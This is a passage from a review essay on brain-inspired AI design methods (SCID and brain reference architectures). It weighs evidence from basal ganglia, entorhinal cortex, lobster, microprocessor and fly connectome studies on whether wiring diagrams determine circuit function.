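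Anatomical evidence supports every connection in this diagram, but Yamauchi and colleagues acknowledge that they selected connections to suit the computation and left out others that the circuit may have. Anatomy therefore kept the design from including links that the brain lacks, but not from omitting links that it has, some of which might have ruled out the computation.

### Actor-critic learning in the basal ganglia

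The standard illustration of an HCD is a model of how the basal ganglia learn from rewards. This learning is difficult because a reward often arrives long after the action that earned it. A chess player who wins after forty moves doesn't know which of them deserve the credit. In actor-critic reinforcement learning, an actor chooses actions and a critic gives immediate feedback on them. *Silencing the critics* (Takahashi, Schoenbaum and Niv, 2008), a paper on how cocaine affects decisions in rats, compares this solution to hiring a coach who comments on every move.

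The critic learns a value for each situation, written V(s), which estimates the total reward still to come. After each step it compares its earlier estimate with what happened. The difference is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, s is the situation before the step and s′ the situation after it. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Takahashi and colleagues leave the discount out, which amounts to setting it to 1, while *Causal Evidence for Induction of Pessimistic Decision-Making in Primates* includes it. The critic and the actor then both learn from the same error:

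new V(s) = old V(s) + ηδ

new tendency to take action a in s = old tendency + ηδ

The learning rate η sets the size of each correction.

Suppose a rat is standing at a lever, and its critic gives this situation a value of 0.4. The rat presses the lever, receives a reward of 1, and the trial ends, so the next value is 0. With a discount of 0.9, the error is 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.4 = 0.6, which is positive because the outcome was better than expected. With a learning rate of 0.1, the situation's value rises by 0.06 to 0.46, and the actor's tendency to press the lever also rises by 0.06.

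Suppose that on the next trial a light, whose value is still 0, comes on just before the rat reaches the lever. No reward arrives yet, but the rat has moved to a situation worth 0.46, so the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.46 − 0 = 0.414, and the light's value rises to about 0.04. Over many trials, value spreads back from the reward to the events that predict it, which eventually lets the critic evaluate early moves. If the rat now presses the lever and gets nothing, the error is 0 − 0.46 = −0.46, and the rat becomes a little less likely to press.

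To turn this into an HCD, the designer assigns each quantity to a circuit. Yamakawa assigns the calculation of action values to the matrix, one of two intermingled tissue types in the striatum, the main input structure of the basal ganglia. The substantia nigra pars compacta (SNc) becomes the component that calculates the TD error, and its dopamine projection becomes the link that carries it. Synapses in the striatum are also suited to the learning step. Takahashi and colleagues describe how a synapse from the cortex onto a striatal neuron strengthens when both cells are active and dopamine is present, and weakens when both are active without dopamine.

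Researchers disagree about where the critic's values belong:

| Component | Patch–matrix mapping | Ventral–dorsal mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's values, V(s) | Patches (also called striosomes) | Ventral striatum |
| Actor's tendencies | Matrix | Dorsolateral striatum |
| TD error, δ | Dopamine neurons | Dopamine neurons in the SNc and the nearby ventral tegmental area |

Takahashi and colleagues report that others challenged the earlier patch–matrix mapping on anatomical grounds, because it was hard to see how the critic's values could reach all the dopamine neurons that need them. The ventral striatum fits the anatomy better because it projects both to the dopamine neurons that send signals back to it and to those that send signals to the dorsal striatum. It can therefore influence the error that both the critic and the actor receive. SCID's rejection step calls for this kind of argument.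 Yet Yamakawa's diagram, adapted partly from Takahashi and colleagues, still places the action values in the matrix, as in the mapping they had moved away from.

That isn't necessarily a mistake. *Prefrontal modulation of striatal engagement*, a 2026 review, describes both versions and cites evidence for the patches, including recordings in which the patches represented outcomes more strongly than the matrix did. But the method's textbook example has had two rival mappings for well over a decade, so designers modeling less familiar regions should expect at least as much trouble.

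The example is also weak evidence that SCID can discover functions, because nobody used SCID to find this one. Theorists had linked actor-critic learning to the basal ganglia by 1995, partly from recordings of dopamine neurons. Yamakawa presents the example as a well-known case to illustrate a finished design.

### Locating path integration

The first real application concerned path integration, the ability to track one's position by adding up one's movements. A rat that runs east from a known spot at 20 centimetres per second for a tenth of a second can work out, even in the dark, that it is now 2 centimetres further east. Neuroscientists had traced this ability to the medial entorhinal cortex (MEC), a region with several layers next to the hippocampus, but they didn't know which layer or cell type was responsible.

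Fukawa and colleagues reviewed 77 papers and drew a diagram of the connections between the medial entorhinal cortex, the hippocampus and their neighbours. They added the kinds of cell found in each region, including grid cells, speed cells and head-direction cells, which fire when the animal faces a particular way. They then wrote out an algorithm for tracking the animal's position. In each cycle of the theta rhythm, a brain wave that repeats roughly every 80 to 250 milliseconds, the circuit takes the last known position, adds the movement since then, and sends the result to the hippocampus. Small errors accumulate, so the hippocampus corrects the estimate using visual landmarks and returns it as the starting point for the next cycle.

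The algorithm implies conditions that the responsible circuit has to meet, and Fukawa and colleagues checked the candidates against these one at a time:

| Condition | Candidates left |
|---|---|
| Contains grid cells | Seven: stellate cells in layer II, pyramidal cells in layer II, layers III, Va and Vb, and two neighbouring regions, the presubiculum and parasubiculum |
| Has a route to the parts of the hippocampus that correct the estimate | Five: layer II pyramidal cells and layer Va drop out |
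| Receives a prediction of the animal's speed | Two: layer II stellate cells and layer III |
| Receives the corrected position | The same two |
| Receives head direction | The same two |
| Receives current speed | Not usable, because nobody knows where the speed signal originates |

Yamakawa (2021) says this work identified the site responsible for path integration, which overstates the result because two candidates remained. Fukawa and colleagues lean towards the stellate cells, partly because switching these off impairs spatial learning, but they call this conjecture. They suggest experiments that could help, such as testing whether cells in the parasubiculum represent the animal's past position. If those cells do, the case for the stellate cells gets stronger, since past position would then reach layer II by that route.

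The step that eliminates the most candidates for the site of path integration, reducing them from five to two, is also the least secure. It depends on where the brain predicts speed, which Fukawa and colleagues had worked out by the same procedure. They assumed that a circuit predicts speed by subtracting one recent position from another, so it must receive two positions at once. Only layers III and Vb receive projections from two different parts of the hippocampal system, so one of these layers must make the prediction. They then ruled out layer Vb as the site of path integration partly by assuming that one region would not do both jobs. If the brain predicts speed in some other way, the three rejected candidates could be possible again.

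The result also depended heavily on recordings. The first condition used the known locations of grid cells, not wiring, to produce the list of seven candidates. Yamakawa's main argument for SCID is that it can reach circuits where such clues are missing, but it was first applied to a part of the brain with unusually many of them. The result shows that the procedure can usefully organise scattered findings and expose gaps in them, but it is much weaker evidence of how well designers would do with wiring alone.

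This study predates the method's final form. *Brain-inspired probabilistic generative model for double articulation analysis of spoken language* (2022) reports that Yamakawa formally adopted SCID afterwards, and applies it to left-hemisphere regions, including the primary auditory cortex. *Hippocampal formation-inspired probabilistic generative model* (2021) applies the same steps to the hippocampus and its surroundings. Each of these designs covers only part of the brain.

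### Starting from the function instead

SCID is difficult to apply to abilities that involve many parts of the brain at once. The designer needs a map of the whole region down to its uniform circuits, and then has to divide an abstract function among all of them. *Brain-consistent architecture for imagination* (Yamakawa, Fukawa and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes a function-oriented version that reverses the order. The designer defines an ability and lists its requirements, finds a set of functions that would meet them, and designs components that exchange defined signals. After that, the designer looks for brain regions that match the components. If no region suits a component, the designer divides up the functions differently.

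They applied it to imagination, which they define as manipulating representations to generate new patterns in a way that depends on the "mode". The mode is the context that determines how an imagined pattern is interpreted, for example as past, future, an intention, or somebody else's belief. An image of yourself locking the front door can be a memory or a plan, and if you mistake the plan for a memory, you may leave the house unlocked.

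They derive six requirements from the definition. Imagined patterns must be able to influence behaviour, and ordinary real-time behaviour must continue meanwhile. The system must be able to combine representations from widely separated parts of memory and manipulate them in a way that suits the mode. It must also stay in one mode through a series of images and store each result with its mode for later use.

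Yamakawa and colleagues then add two constraints that they believe apply to the neocortex. A computer can copy its representation of a cat and edit the copy, but they argue that the neocortex has no mechanism for duplicating what a group of neurons has learned to respond to. They also argue that a local group of neurons can be in only one mode at a time, such as perceiving or imagining. If 80 of 100 "cat" neurons stood for a cat in view and 20 for a cat seen yesterday, the brain would have trouble keeping the two cats apart. The neocortex therefore has to use the same neurons for both modes at different times, and some mechanism has to control which parts are imagining at any moment. The design depends heavily on the second constraint, which the paper bases on intuition.

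The resulting architecture has five components:

| Component | What it does | Proposed brain region |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed memory | Represents things, and turns sensing into action | Neocortex |
| Imaginary zone maker | Cuts part of the neocortex off from the senses | Claustrum, a thin structure with links to much of the neocortex |
| Routing conductor | Connects cortical areas so that their contents can combine | Thalamus together with the basal ganglia |
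| Mode memory | Holds the current mode | An agranular cortical area, meaning one without the usual input layer |
| Recorder | Stores patterns with their modes and replays them | Hippocampal formation, which includes the entorhinal cortex |

Suppose someone imagines tomorrow's dinner while walking home. Higher areas of the neocortex send the claustrum a signal specifying which areas to use. The claustrum activates inhibitory neurons in layer 4 of those areas, which block signals from the senses, while the rest of the neocortex keeps guiding the walk. The mode memory holds "future" and sends it to the basal ganglia, which release cells in the thalamus that send the same slow rhythm to several cortical areas. Areas that share the rhythm can exchange information, so the image of a table can combine with the face of a guest. The hippocampal formation stores the scene with its mode, so the person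 doesn't later mistake it for a memory of a real dinner.

This account of how imagination might work is clear and draws partly on anatomy. Yamakawa and colleagues chose between two widely connected structures, the claustrum and the thalamus, for the routing function. Marking out an imaginary zone among ten cortical areas takes only ten on-off settings, but routing between those areas involves 45 possible pairs, so they assign routing to the thalamus, the larger structure. The relevant thalamic cells also project to layer 1, which suits them to adjusting communication between areas, while the claustrum's projections to layer 4 suit it to blocking input.

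But anatomy constrains this design much less than it constrained the search for path integration. The paper lists eleven signals between the components and the outside world, and all of them start or end in the neocortex. The claustrum, the thalamus and the hippocampal formation each receive signals from broad areas of the neocortex and send signals back. Using a map that showed only whole regions, a designer could assign the roles of zone maker, routing conductor and recorder to these three structures in any of six ways and find a projection for nearly every signal. The choice among the six depends on finer details, such as size and layers, and on what researchers already believed about each structure, such as the hippocampus's role in memory.

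Some of the matches between components and brain regions were also built into the design. Yamakawa and colleagues assume that distributed memory is the neocortex. For the other components, they advise designers to consider the later mapping when dividing up the functions, so that they don't have to start again. This is sensible, but it makes a good fit partly a product of the design process. They nevertheless treat the agreement between components and regions as considerable support for the hypothesis. The evidence would be stronger if they had drawn up several rival sets of functions and found that only one could be mapped. They also couldn't say which agranular area holds the mode, though they consider the anterior cingulate cortex promising.

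They acknowledge that the main weakness comes from working from a single abstract function, which leaves the range of possible hypotheses too wide and makes it hard to keep the designer's arbitrary choices out of the result. They accept this because ordinary SCID could not have produced a design for imagination. They also concede that many architectures could imagine things, but they expect far fewer to support the full range of human abilities, and they think following the brain helps with that. They expect that an earlier architecture for imagination by Marques and Holland, which effectively followed the first three steps without mapping the parts to the brain, might perform well on tasks that need imagination but would be difficult to combine with other abilities. They offer no test of that prediction.

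Their other reason is that the broad design is meant as a first draft. It gives each region a provisional top-level function, which ordinary SCID needs to begin. Designers can then examine one region at a time in detail, and change the overall architecture if a function doesn't fit. Their first example is the claustrum, which could well require such a change. They note that other researchers have proposed roles for it in attention, picking out important stimuli, and consciousness. They also cite an experiment in which its effects on the neocortex varied with the area, layer and cell type, a more complicated pattern than simply blocking sensory input.

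## Why the same wiring can serve different functions

Designers who use SCID infer a circuit's function from its wiring, with help from whatever else neuroscientists know about it. The underdetermination objection is that the same wiring is compatible with too many functions for this to work reliably. A circuit's behaviour, F(G, θ), depends on its wiring diagram, G, and on everything else about it, θ, including how strong each synapse is, how quickly each neuron responds, and which chemicals surround the cells. The same diagram can produce a different behaviour if θ changes, so a designer with a perfect map can still assign the wrong function. Different diagrams can also produce the same behaviour if each has a suitable θ, so software can act exactly like a brain circuit but work quite differently inside.

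The same wiring can serve different functions. How much this matters depends on how many functions are still possible after the designer has used everything in the wiring map, and on whether anyone can tell those functions apart.

### A circuit that forgets or remembers

Take a population of neurons that excites itself. In a BIF it would be one circuit with an arrow that leaves it and comes back. Let x be the population's activity, I its input from elsewhere, w the strength of the self-excitation, and τ the time constant of the neurons, here 20 milliseconds. A standard simple model is:

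τ dx/dt = −x + wx + I

When the input stops, I is zero and the equation becomes dx/dt = −x(1 − w)/τ. So x decays exponentially with an effective time constant of τ/(1 − w), which is the time the activity takes to fall to about 37% of its starting value.

| Self-excitation, w | Effective time constant | Activity left after 100 ms | Activity left after 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 ms | 0.7% | None |
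| 0.5 | 40 ms | 8% | None |
| 0.98 | 1 s | 90% | 37% |
| 0.99 | 2 s | 95% | 61% |

At a strength of 0.5, the population's activity follows the current input and fades almost as soon as the input ends. At 0.99, the population can hold a telephone digit long enough for a person to find a pen. The wiring diagram is the same in both cases. Increasing the strength by about 1%, from 0.98 to 0.99, doubles how long the memory lasts, and at 1 the activity never fades. The axon counts in a BIF don't help much in telling these cases apart because the same number of axons can form weak or strong synapses.

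Strength also affects the "capabilities" that SCID designers read from common wiring motifs. In the earlier example of reciprocal inhibition, each population subtracted twice the other's output, and the stronger one silenced the weaker. If each subtracts only half, the same inputs of 1.0 and 0.8 lead to outputs of 0.8 and 0.4. The difference grows from 0.2 to 0.4, but both populations stay active. The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative's guide treats switching as something this circuit does wherever it occurs, but the circuit switches only if the inhibition is strong enough.

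A designer who knew the dynamics completely would still not know what the signals mean. A population with w close to 1 roughly adds up its inputs over time. If the inputs represent speed, the total represents distance travelled. If they represent evidence that a cloud of dots is drifting left, the total is a running tally that could be used to make a decision. A component diagram has to show what the total represents, which depends on what the neighbouring circuits' signals mean, and the designer may have had to guess that too.

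### Many circuits for one rhythm

The classic evidence comes from the lobster's stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons. It produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire bursts in a fixed order. Anatomists had already mapped the connections, so Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) could examine how precise the circuit's other properties have to be for the rhythm to work.

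The model circuit had three neurons and seven synapses. Each synapse could have five or six strengths, from zero to strong enough to overwhelm the receiving cell, which gave 135,000 combinations. Each neuron had five or six versions, all realistic in isolation, which gave another 150 combinations. Every set of synapse strengths was simulated with every set of neurons, for a total of 20,250,000 circuits.

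About 4 million of these, or 20%, fired their bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then applied a stricter test. They took 15 measurements of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst, and required every one to fall within the normal range for 99 real lobsters. That left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2%, which included all 150 combinations of neurons. Six of the seven synapses covered the full range of strengths, including zero, so some working circuits lacked a connection that was strong in others. The seventh synapse was almost always weak, as it is in real lobsters, so the rhythm does fix some details of the circuit.

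The same simulations also show that one wiring diagram can produce several behaviours. Prinz and colleagues present five circuits with identical synaptic strengths but different neurons. One produced a normal rhythm. In another, two of the three neurons were silent, and in a third, the bursts came in the wrong order.

*Models Wagging the Dog* questions whether real circuits vary this much and whether a database of models is a suitable way to find out. Lobsters may use only a small part of the range that would work, which is important for biology. This matters less for the underdetermination objection, which requires only that the alternatives would work.

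Later modellers have found similar variety. In May 2026, *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* reported on a set of artificial circuits that produced the pyloric sequence with the same order of starts and stops, even though seven of their 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of the permitted range. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* used 100 versions of the lobster model with different parameters but similar output. The rhythm withstood changes to the synapses better than changes to the neurons' own electrical properties. This is a difficulty for brain reference architectures, because a BIF records connections in detail but has no field for the neurons' electrical properties.

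As *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* explains, a circuit has far more adjustable parameters than its output has independent features, so many settings must produce the same result. Experimenters can sometimes tell these settings apart by disturbing the circuit. For instance, a pulse of current shifts the timing of a rhythm by an amount that depends on the strengths of particular connections.

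### One circuit in different chemical states

Transmitters called neuromodulators, such as dopamine, can also change a neuron's properties from moment to moment without changing the wiring. If a neuromodulator raised w from 0.5 to 0.99 in the earlier example, a circuit that had been losing its input would begin to retain it.

Cornelia Bargmann, who studies worms, and Eve Marder, who studies crustaceans, argued in their 2013 article *From the connectome to brain function* that one wiring diagram contains many potential circuits, and that neuromodulators help determine which of them is in use. On this view, a theory that correctly describes what a circuit does in one state could be wrong about the same circuit when the animal is hungry or asleep.

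*Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) models this idea mathematically in circuits that produce rhythmic movements. In the model, every connection stays fixed, and adjusting only the neurons' internal properties is enough to move the network from one rhythm to another. Changing the connections is less reliable, because neurons that behave alike in isolation can have very different internal properties and so respond differently to the same change.

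This casts doubt on the assumption that a uniform circuit carries one kind of signal. A BIF shows that a modulatory projection reaches a circuit, but not how many states the projection produces. A designer could treat the neuromodulator as an extra input that switches a component between functions. The format allows this, but the designer must then find a function for each state, and the anatomical evidence is the same for every state.

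### A chip with a complete wiring diagram

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether neuroscientists would do better if they had more data. They studied a machine that engineers fully understand, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and early Atari consoles. Hobbyists had photographed the chip and reconstructed the connections of all 3,510 transistors, which gave Jonas and Kording the equivalent of a perfect connectome. Their simulation of the chip ran three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which they treated as the chip's behaviours.

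"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" applied neuroscientists' usual methods to a simulated chip running video games. Removing the transistors one at a time made no difference in 1,565 cases and stopped every game in 1,560. The remaining 385 removals stopped some games but not others. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two binary digits, which one game happened to need at that moment and another didn't. So if removing a transistor stops only Donkey Kong, that doesn't show the transistor is specialized for Donkey Kong.

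An analysis of the chip's wiring did little better. An algorithm sorted the transistors into types by their connections, and some types matched real roles, such as holding a value between clock ticks. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the sorting didn't show that the chip fetches instructions from memory, decodes them and carries them out.

The chip is also one of the clearest examples of a single wiring diagram serving different functions. It ran both Donkey Kong and Pitfall with the same wiring because the games were in the software. In the brain, learned synaptic strengths might play a part similar to the software's.

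Defenders of SCID can fairly answer some of this criticism by pointing out that Jonas and Kording tried methods that look for structure in data, while SCID designers start with a proposed overall function and work downwards. An engineer who suspected that the chip executed stored instructions would know to look for an adder and registers. But that suspicion would come from knowing about computers, and nobody has comparable knowledge of general intelligence. Jonas and Kording recommend testing methods on artificial systems with known answers, and SCID is well suited to such a test. Designers could receive the wiring of an unfamiliar chip and a description of its overall job, and engineers could then check the designers' component diagrams against the real design.

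Jonas and Kording still could not have simulated the chip without its wiring. In *Connectomes*, a review of work on the fruit fly, Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) draw a more hopeful lesson from microprocessors, which is that nobody could reverse-engineer one without a wiring diagram. They call connectomes necessary but not sufficient for understanding a nervous system.

### What researchers have predicted from the fly's wiring

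The best case for predicting what neurons do from their wiring comes from the fly's visual system. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types, joined by about 1.5 million connections. They aimed to predict what each type of neuron responds to without using any recordings of its activity.

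They had to add a lot to the wiring. They used data on genes for neurotransmitters and receptors to determine whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory. They assumed a simple equation for each neuron's voltage and gave all neurons of a type the same properties. This left 734 unknown numbers, but there would have been well over a million if they had not known the connections. Finally, they assumed that the circuit's job is to detect motion. They adjusted the unknown numbers by training the model on video until it could estimate how each part of the scene was moving.

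They trained 50 models in this way and compared the ten best with the results of 26 earlier experiments. Fly neurons differ in whether they respond more to brightening or to darkening, and the ten models' typical prediction of this preference was correct for all 32 cell types in which it was known from experiments. The models also correctly identified T4 and T5 cells as motion detectors.

When Lappalainen and colleagues kept the full wiring but replaced the trained parameters with random ones, the models still predicted neurons' responses to brightening and darkening well, but predicted their responses to the direction of motion poorly. The wiring and the signs of the connections were enough to predict the responses to brightening and darkening, but predicting the responses to motion also required training on the task.

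Even the wiring and the task together did not settle everything. For the T4c cell, which responds to upward motion in real flies, the 50 models fell into three groups:

| What T4c does in the model | Average error on the motion task |
|---|---|
| Detects upward motion (correct) | 5.297 |
| Detects downward motion | 5.316 |
| Does not detect direction | 5.357 |

The models in which T4c detected the opposite direction of motion performed only about 0.4% worse than the correct ones. The reversal happened because two types of cell that feed into T4c had swapped their preferences for light and dark. A designer who reached this version by reasoning alone would have found no contradiction in it. A single recording from T4c would have been enough to expose the mistake and correct the two input cell types as well.

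In another test, Lappalainen and colleagues gave the models only the connections between cell types, not those between individual neurons, and the predictions were poor even after training. A BIF contains roughly this kind of mesoscopic information. T4 cells illustrate why it isn't enough. They detect motion by combining quick excitation from one point in the visual field with delayed inhibition from one side of that point. An arrow from one cell type to another doesn't show which side the inhibition comes from, and that side determines which direction of motion the cell detects.

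They also simulated the procedure on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, to see when it should work. When the networks had 10% of their possible connections, a model given only which connections existed predicted the neurons' activity with a typical correlation of 0.85. At 80%, the correlation fell to 0.38, because a dense network can do the same task in more ways. When the model was also given rough estimates of connection strength, the correlation stayed above 0.9 at every density.

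Grouping neurons into populations makes a sparse network look dense. Suppose two populations have 100 neurons each, and each neuron in one has a 1% chance of contacting each neuron in the other. The chance that the populations have no contact is 0.99^10,000, or about 1 in 10⁴³, so the map will show an arrow between them. Real wiring isn't random, and many pairs of populations lack connections, but a BIF necessarily loses some of the sparseness that made the fly model work.

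In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Philip Shiu and colleagues built a larger model, covering more than 125,000 neurons of the adult fly. They added less to the wiring than Lappalainen and colleagues did. Every neuron followed the same simple firing rule, the predicted neurotransmitter determined each connection's sign, and the number of synapses determined its strength. They did not train the model on a task. When they activated the neurons that taste sugar, the model predicted which other neurons would respond and which ones the fly needs to start feeding, and experiments supported many of these predictions. To interpret the model's inputs and outputs, however, they relied on earlier biology that had established what the activated neurons sense and which motor neurons extend the fly's mouthparts.

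Some predictions have required no simulation. Kyllmann and Keesey describe two types of neuron, TuTuA1 and TuTuA2, that lie between two groups of visual cells, LC10a and LC10c. TuTuA1 receives signals from LC10a and inhibits LC10c, while TuTuA2 does the reverse. Researchers recognised this as a toggle switch between two streams of information about small objects. The wiring also linked the switch to neurons involved in aggression, which suggested that an aggressive state should affect it. An experiment later confirmed that aggressive behaviour depends on the switch. Researchers also split the visual system's Dm3 cells into three subtypes by their connections and predicted that they play a role in seeing shapes. Recordings then supported this prediction.

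The researchers did something close to what SCID designers hope to do. They found a motif, considered what it can do, and used the known roles of its neighbours to work out what it is for. But they had synapse-level maps that could distinguish TuTuA1 from TuTuA2, and they were working near the eyes, where earlier experiments had established the roles of many neighbours.

### How much recording is enough

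If wiring alone is insufficient, researchers need to know how much other information it takes to predict a circuit's activity. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied this in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, using pairs of artificial networks. The "teacher" network stands for a real brain circuit. The "student" network has the same connections but lacks the teacher's settings for individual neurons, such as how strongly each responds to its input. They trained the student to reproduce the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it also matched the rest.

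The student with the teacher's wiring succeeded well above chance, as long as enough neurons had been recorded. Students without that wiring failed. The researchers tested this on several networks, including two with wiring from real flies: the circuit that controls a larva's movements and the one that tracks an adult's heading. So the connectome did not determine the activity, but it made it possible to infer the whole network's activity from a small sample of neurons.

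The number of recordings required depended on the dimensionality of the activity, not the number of neurons. Dimensionality is roughly how many independent patterns the activity combines. In a circuit that tracks heading, for example, a single angle might determine the activity of thousands of neurons, so a few recordings could be enough. A circuit where many things vary independently would need more. The theory also indicates which neurons to record first, which could save experimenters a lot of work.

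This is encouraging for the whole-brain architecture approach, with two reservations. First, the student had a perfect map of individual connections, while a BIF has links between neuron populations, estimated from data on several species. Second, the recordings have to come from the circuit being modeled, and these are hardest to get from the human brain.

Studies of mammals also find that wiring data help but are not sufficient. In *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome*, Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017) note that even the best available wiring data leave realistic models of spiking neurons underconstrained, and they use basic facts about brain activity to narrow down the models. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) built networks from the MICrONS map of mouse visual cortex. The anatomy influenced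 how the networks behaved, but the recorded activity of the neurons was the decisive constraint. That study left out inhibitory neurons, so it may underestimate what a full wiring diagram could do.

### Rival accounts of the cortical column

The neocortex is a much harder case than the fly's eye, and more important for general AI. It repeats a six-layer circuit, and researchers often call a small vertical unit of that circuit a column. If a designer could work out what one column does, the answer might apply to most of the human brain, but a mistake would be repeated just as widely.

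Researchers have interpreted the same layers in several ways. In predictive coding, each area of the neocortex predicts the activity of the area below it in the hierarchy, and the lower area sends back only the prediction error. In 2012, André Bastos and colleagues gave an influential account of how the layers might do this. Yamauchi and colleagues interpret the circuit as performing dynamic Bayesian inference. Jeff Hawkins, a founder of the brain research company Numenta, has argued that each column learns models of whole objects using a reference frame, a set of coordinates attached to the object. When a finger touches a cup, for example, a column would combine the feel of a curved edge with its position on the cup, and gradually identify the object.

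| Layers | Predictive coding | Dynamic Bayesian inference | Reference frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper (2 and 3) | Prediction errors, sent to higher areas | Modulated evidence in layer 2, predictions in layer 3 | The object being sensed |
| Middle (4) | Input from lower areas | Evidence from the senses | The feature at the current location |
| Deep (5 and 6) | Predictions, sent to lower areas | Prior and updated probabilities in layer 5, the most probable state in layer 6 | The location on the object, in layer 6 |

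These accounts overlap, since predictive coding can implement Bayesian inference and a column that models objects could also make predictions. But the differences matter for software because, as the table shows, the same output carries different signals under different accounts. A component built to use a prediction error from layers 2 and 3 will malfunction if it receives the identity of an object.

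The signals also differ between accounts, so recordings from the right layer might distinguish the accounts even though a wiring diagram can't. Suppose a sound has a strength of 8. If the brain expected 8, the prediction error is 0, and if it expected 3, the error is 5. A signal that represents evidence from the senses could be 8 both times. In the reference-frame account, activity in layer 6 should change when a finger moves to another part of a cup, even if both parts feel the same.

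Anatomy does exclude some designs. In the traditional account, signals pass from the thalamus to layer 4, then to layers 2 and 3, and then to layer 5. Yamauchi and colleagues cite more recent findings that the thalamus also projects directly to layer 5. A design in which layer 5 receives only signals that the upper layers have already processed therefore needs revision. But all three accounts can accommodate an extra input, and gaps in the data make this easier. According to Yamauchi and colleagues, anatomists have reported relatively few of the projections to inhibitory neurons, so a theorist who needs one can often assume that it exists but has not yet been reported.

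Some researchers have proposed more than one function for the same circuit, which is another reason for caution. Yamauchi and colleagues developed a second design in which the circuit makes decisions. They also list a 2009 theory by Dileep George and Hawkins in which the layers perform belief propagation, a method for passing probabilities through a network, so Hawkins has helped produce two quite different readings of the circuit. The column may do several of these things, perhaps at different times or in different areas. If so, a specification that gives each population a single meaning will be wrong whichever theory the designer picks.

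### Whether the replies succeed

Defenders of the approach can say that anatomy only has to narrow the search, and the evidence supports this. Knowing the connections reduced the fly model's unknowns from over a million to 734, and Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's student networks failed without them. Pezon, Schmutz and Gerstner (2026), in *Linking neural manifolds to circuit structure in recurrent networks*, found that circuits with different structures can produce equivalent overall activity, but that structure still places specific limits on it. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* tested models on an experiment that was not in their training data, in which researchers use light to switch neurons on or off. Adding biological structure improved the predictions.

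Most of this evidence, however, comes from connections between individual neurons or from models that also use recordings. The closest test of a population-level map is Lappalainen and colleagues' model with only cell-type connections, which did poorly. The test was demanding because they wanted to predict the responses of particular cells, while a software designer may need only the general function. Still, a BIF may not narrow the search as much as a synapse-level connectome does.

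The narrowing also matters for the argument that the brain is a working example of general intelligence. The brain shows only that its own combination of wiring and functions works, not that the same wiring would work with different functions. A designer who copies a circuit's anatomy exactly but sets w to 0.5 when it should be 0.99 has built something without a memory. An engineer may be willing to use a design that the brain doesn't, but then has to build it to find out whether it works.

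The Initiative's answer is to choose wider regions, and research on the fly gives this some support. Lappalainen and colleagues identified 19 cell types whose inputs were arranged in the lopsided way a motion detector needs, but their models predicted that only 12 would detect motion. Modelling the rest of the network and the task distinguished cells that looked equally promising on their own.

But widening the region didn't remove the backwards T4c. That model included the photoreceptors, whose function is known, and 64 cell types with dense information about their connections. The error survived because a second change compensated for it. Wider regions also bring in more neurons with unknown properties. Widening probably helps most when the region reaches the senses, the muscles, or a circuit that experimenters have already recorded. A designer who starts in the middle of the neocortex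 may have to widen the region a long way to reach any of these.

The Initiative also deliberately keeps rival designs. This is more honest than picking one too early, and it protects the project if later evidence rules out a favourite. But if each of 20 regions has three candidate designs, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, ways to assemble a brain. Incompatible interfaces would eliminate many of these, but even if only one in a million were left, there would still be thousands.

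Keeping rival designs is useful only if someone can later choose between them, and performance may be a poor basis for that choice. Kempner Institute's *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* describes how networks trained on the same task often perform equally well with very different internal mechanisms. The fly models that had T4c backwards also performed nearly as well as the correct ones. Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, partly rewired the same fly network while preserving each neuron's number of connections, and found almost no difference in how well it learned over the first few steps. Identifying the design the brain uses will therefore usually require recordings or experiments that disturb the circuit.

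### Recovering the design from development

Another response is to look for the design in the genome rather than in the finished wiring. An animal's genome has to contain instructions for building its brain, and these must be far shorter than a list of the brain's connections. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) gives the numbers for humans. The human genome has 3 billion base pairs, each carrying 2 bits because it can be one of four letters, for a total of 6 billion bits, or about 0.7 gigabytes. The brain has around 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections. Identifying one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so a list of each connection's target alone would need about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, some 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. The genome must therefore encode rules for growing connections, with learning and chance supplying the rest.

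Stan Kerstjens, with Michel and Douglas, proposed a mechanism for part of this in 2022. They also start from the genome's small capacity, which restricts the axon routes it can specify. Würsten (2022) explains their answer in *Network assembly through cell division*. As an embryo's cells divide repeatedly, the pattern of active genes changes. Closely related cells end up with similar patterns, so each pattern works like a postal address, with broad regions corresponding to early divisions and small neighbourhoods to later ones. A growing axon can find its way by following these addresses, so the genome doesn't need a separate instruction for every route.

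In 2026, Kerstjens and Anthony Zador argued that researchers may be able to recover the brain's design by studying how a genome must specify it. A short set of rules would help designers of brain-based AI identify what matters. If the genome can encode only a limited number of distinctions, those distinctions are probably important, and a designer could use them to decide which neurons to group into a uniform circuit. The genome also encodes the ion channels and receptors that determine how neurons respond, so developmental data could supply some of the information missing from a wiring map.

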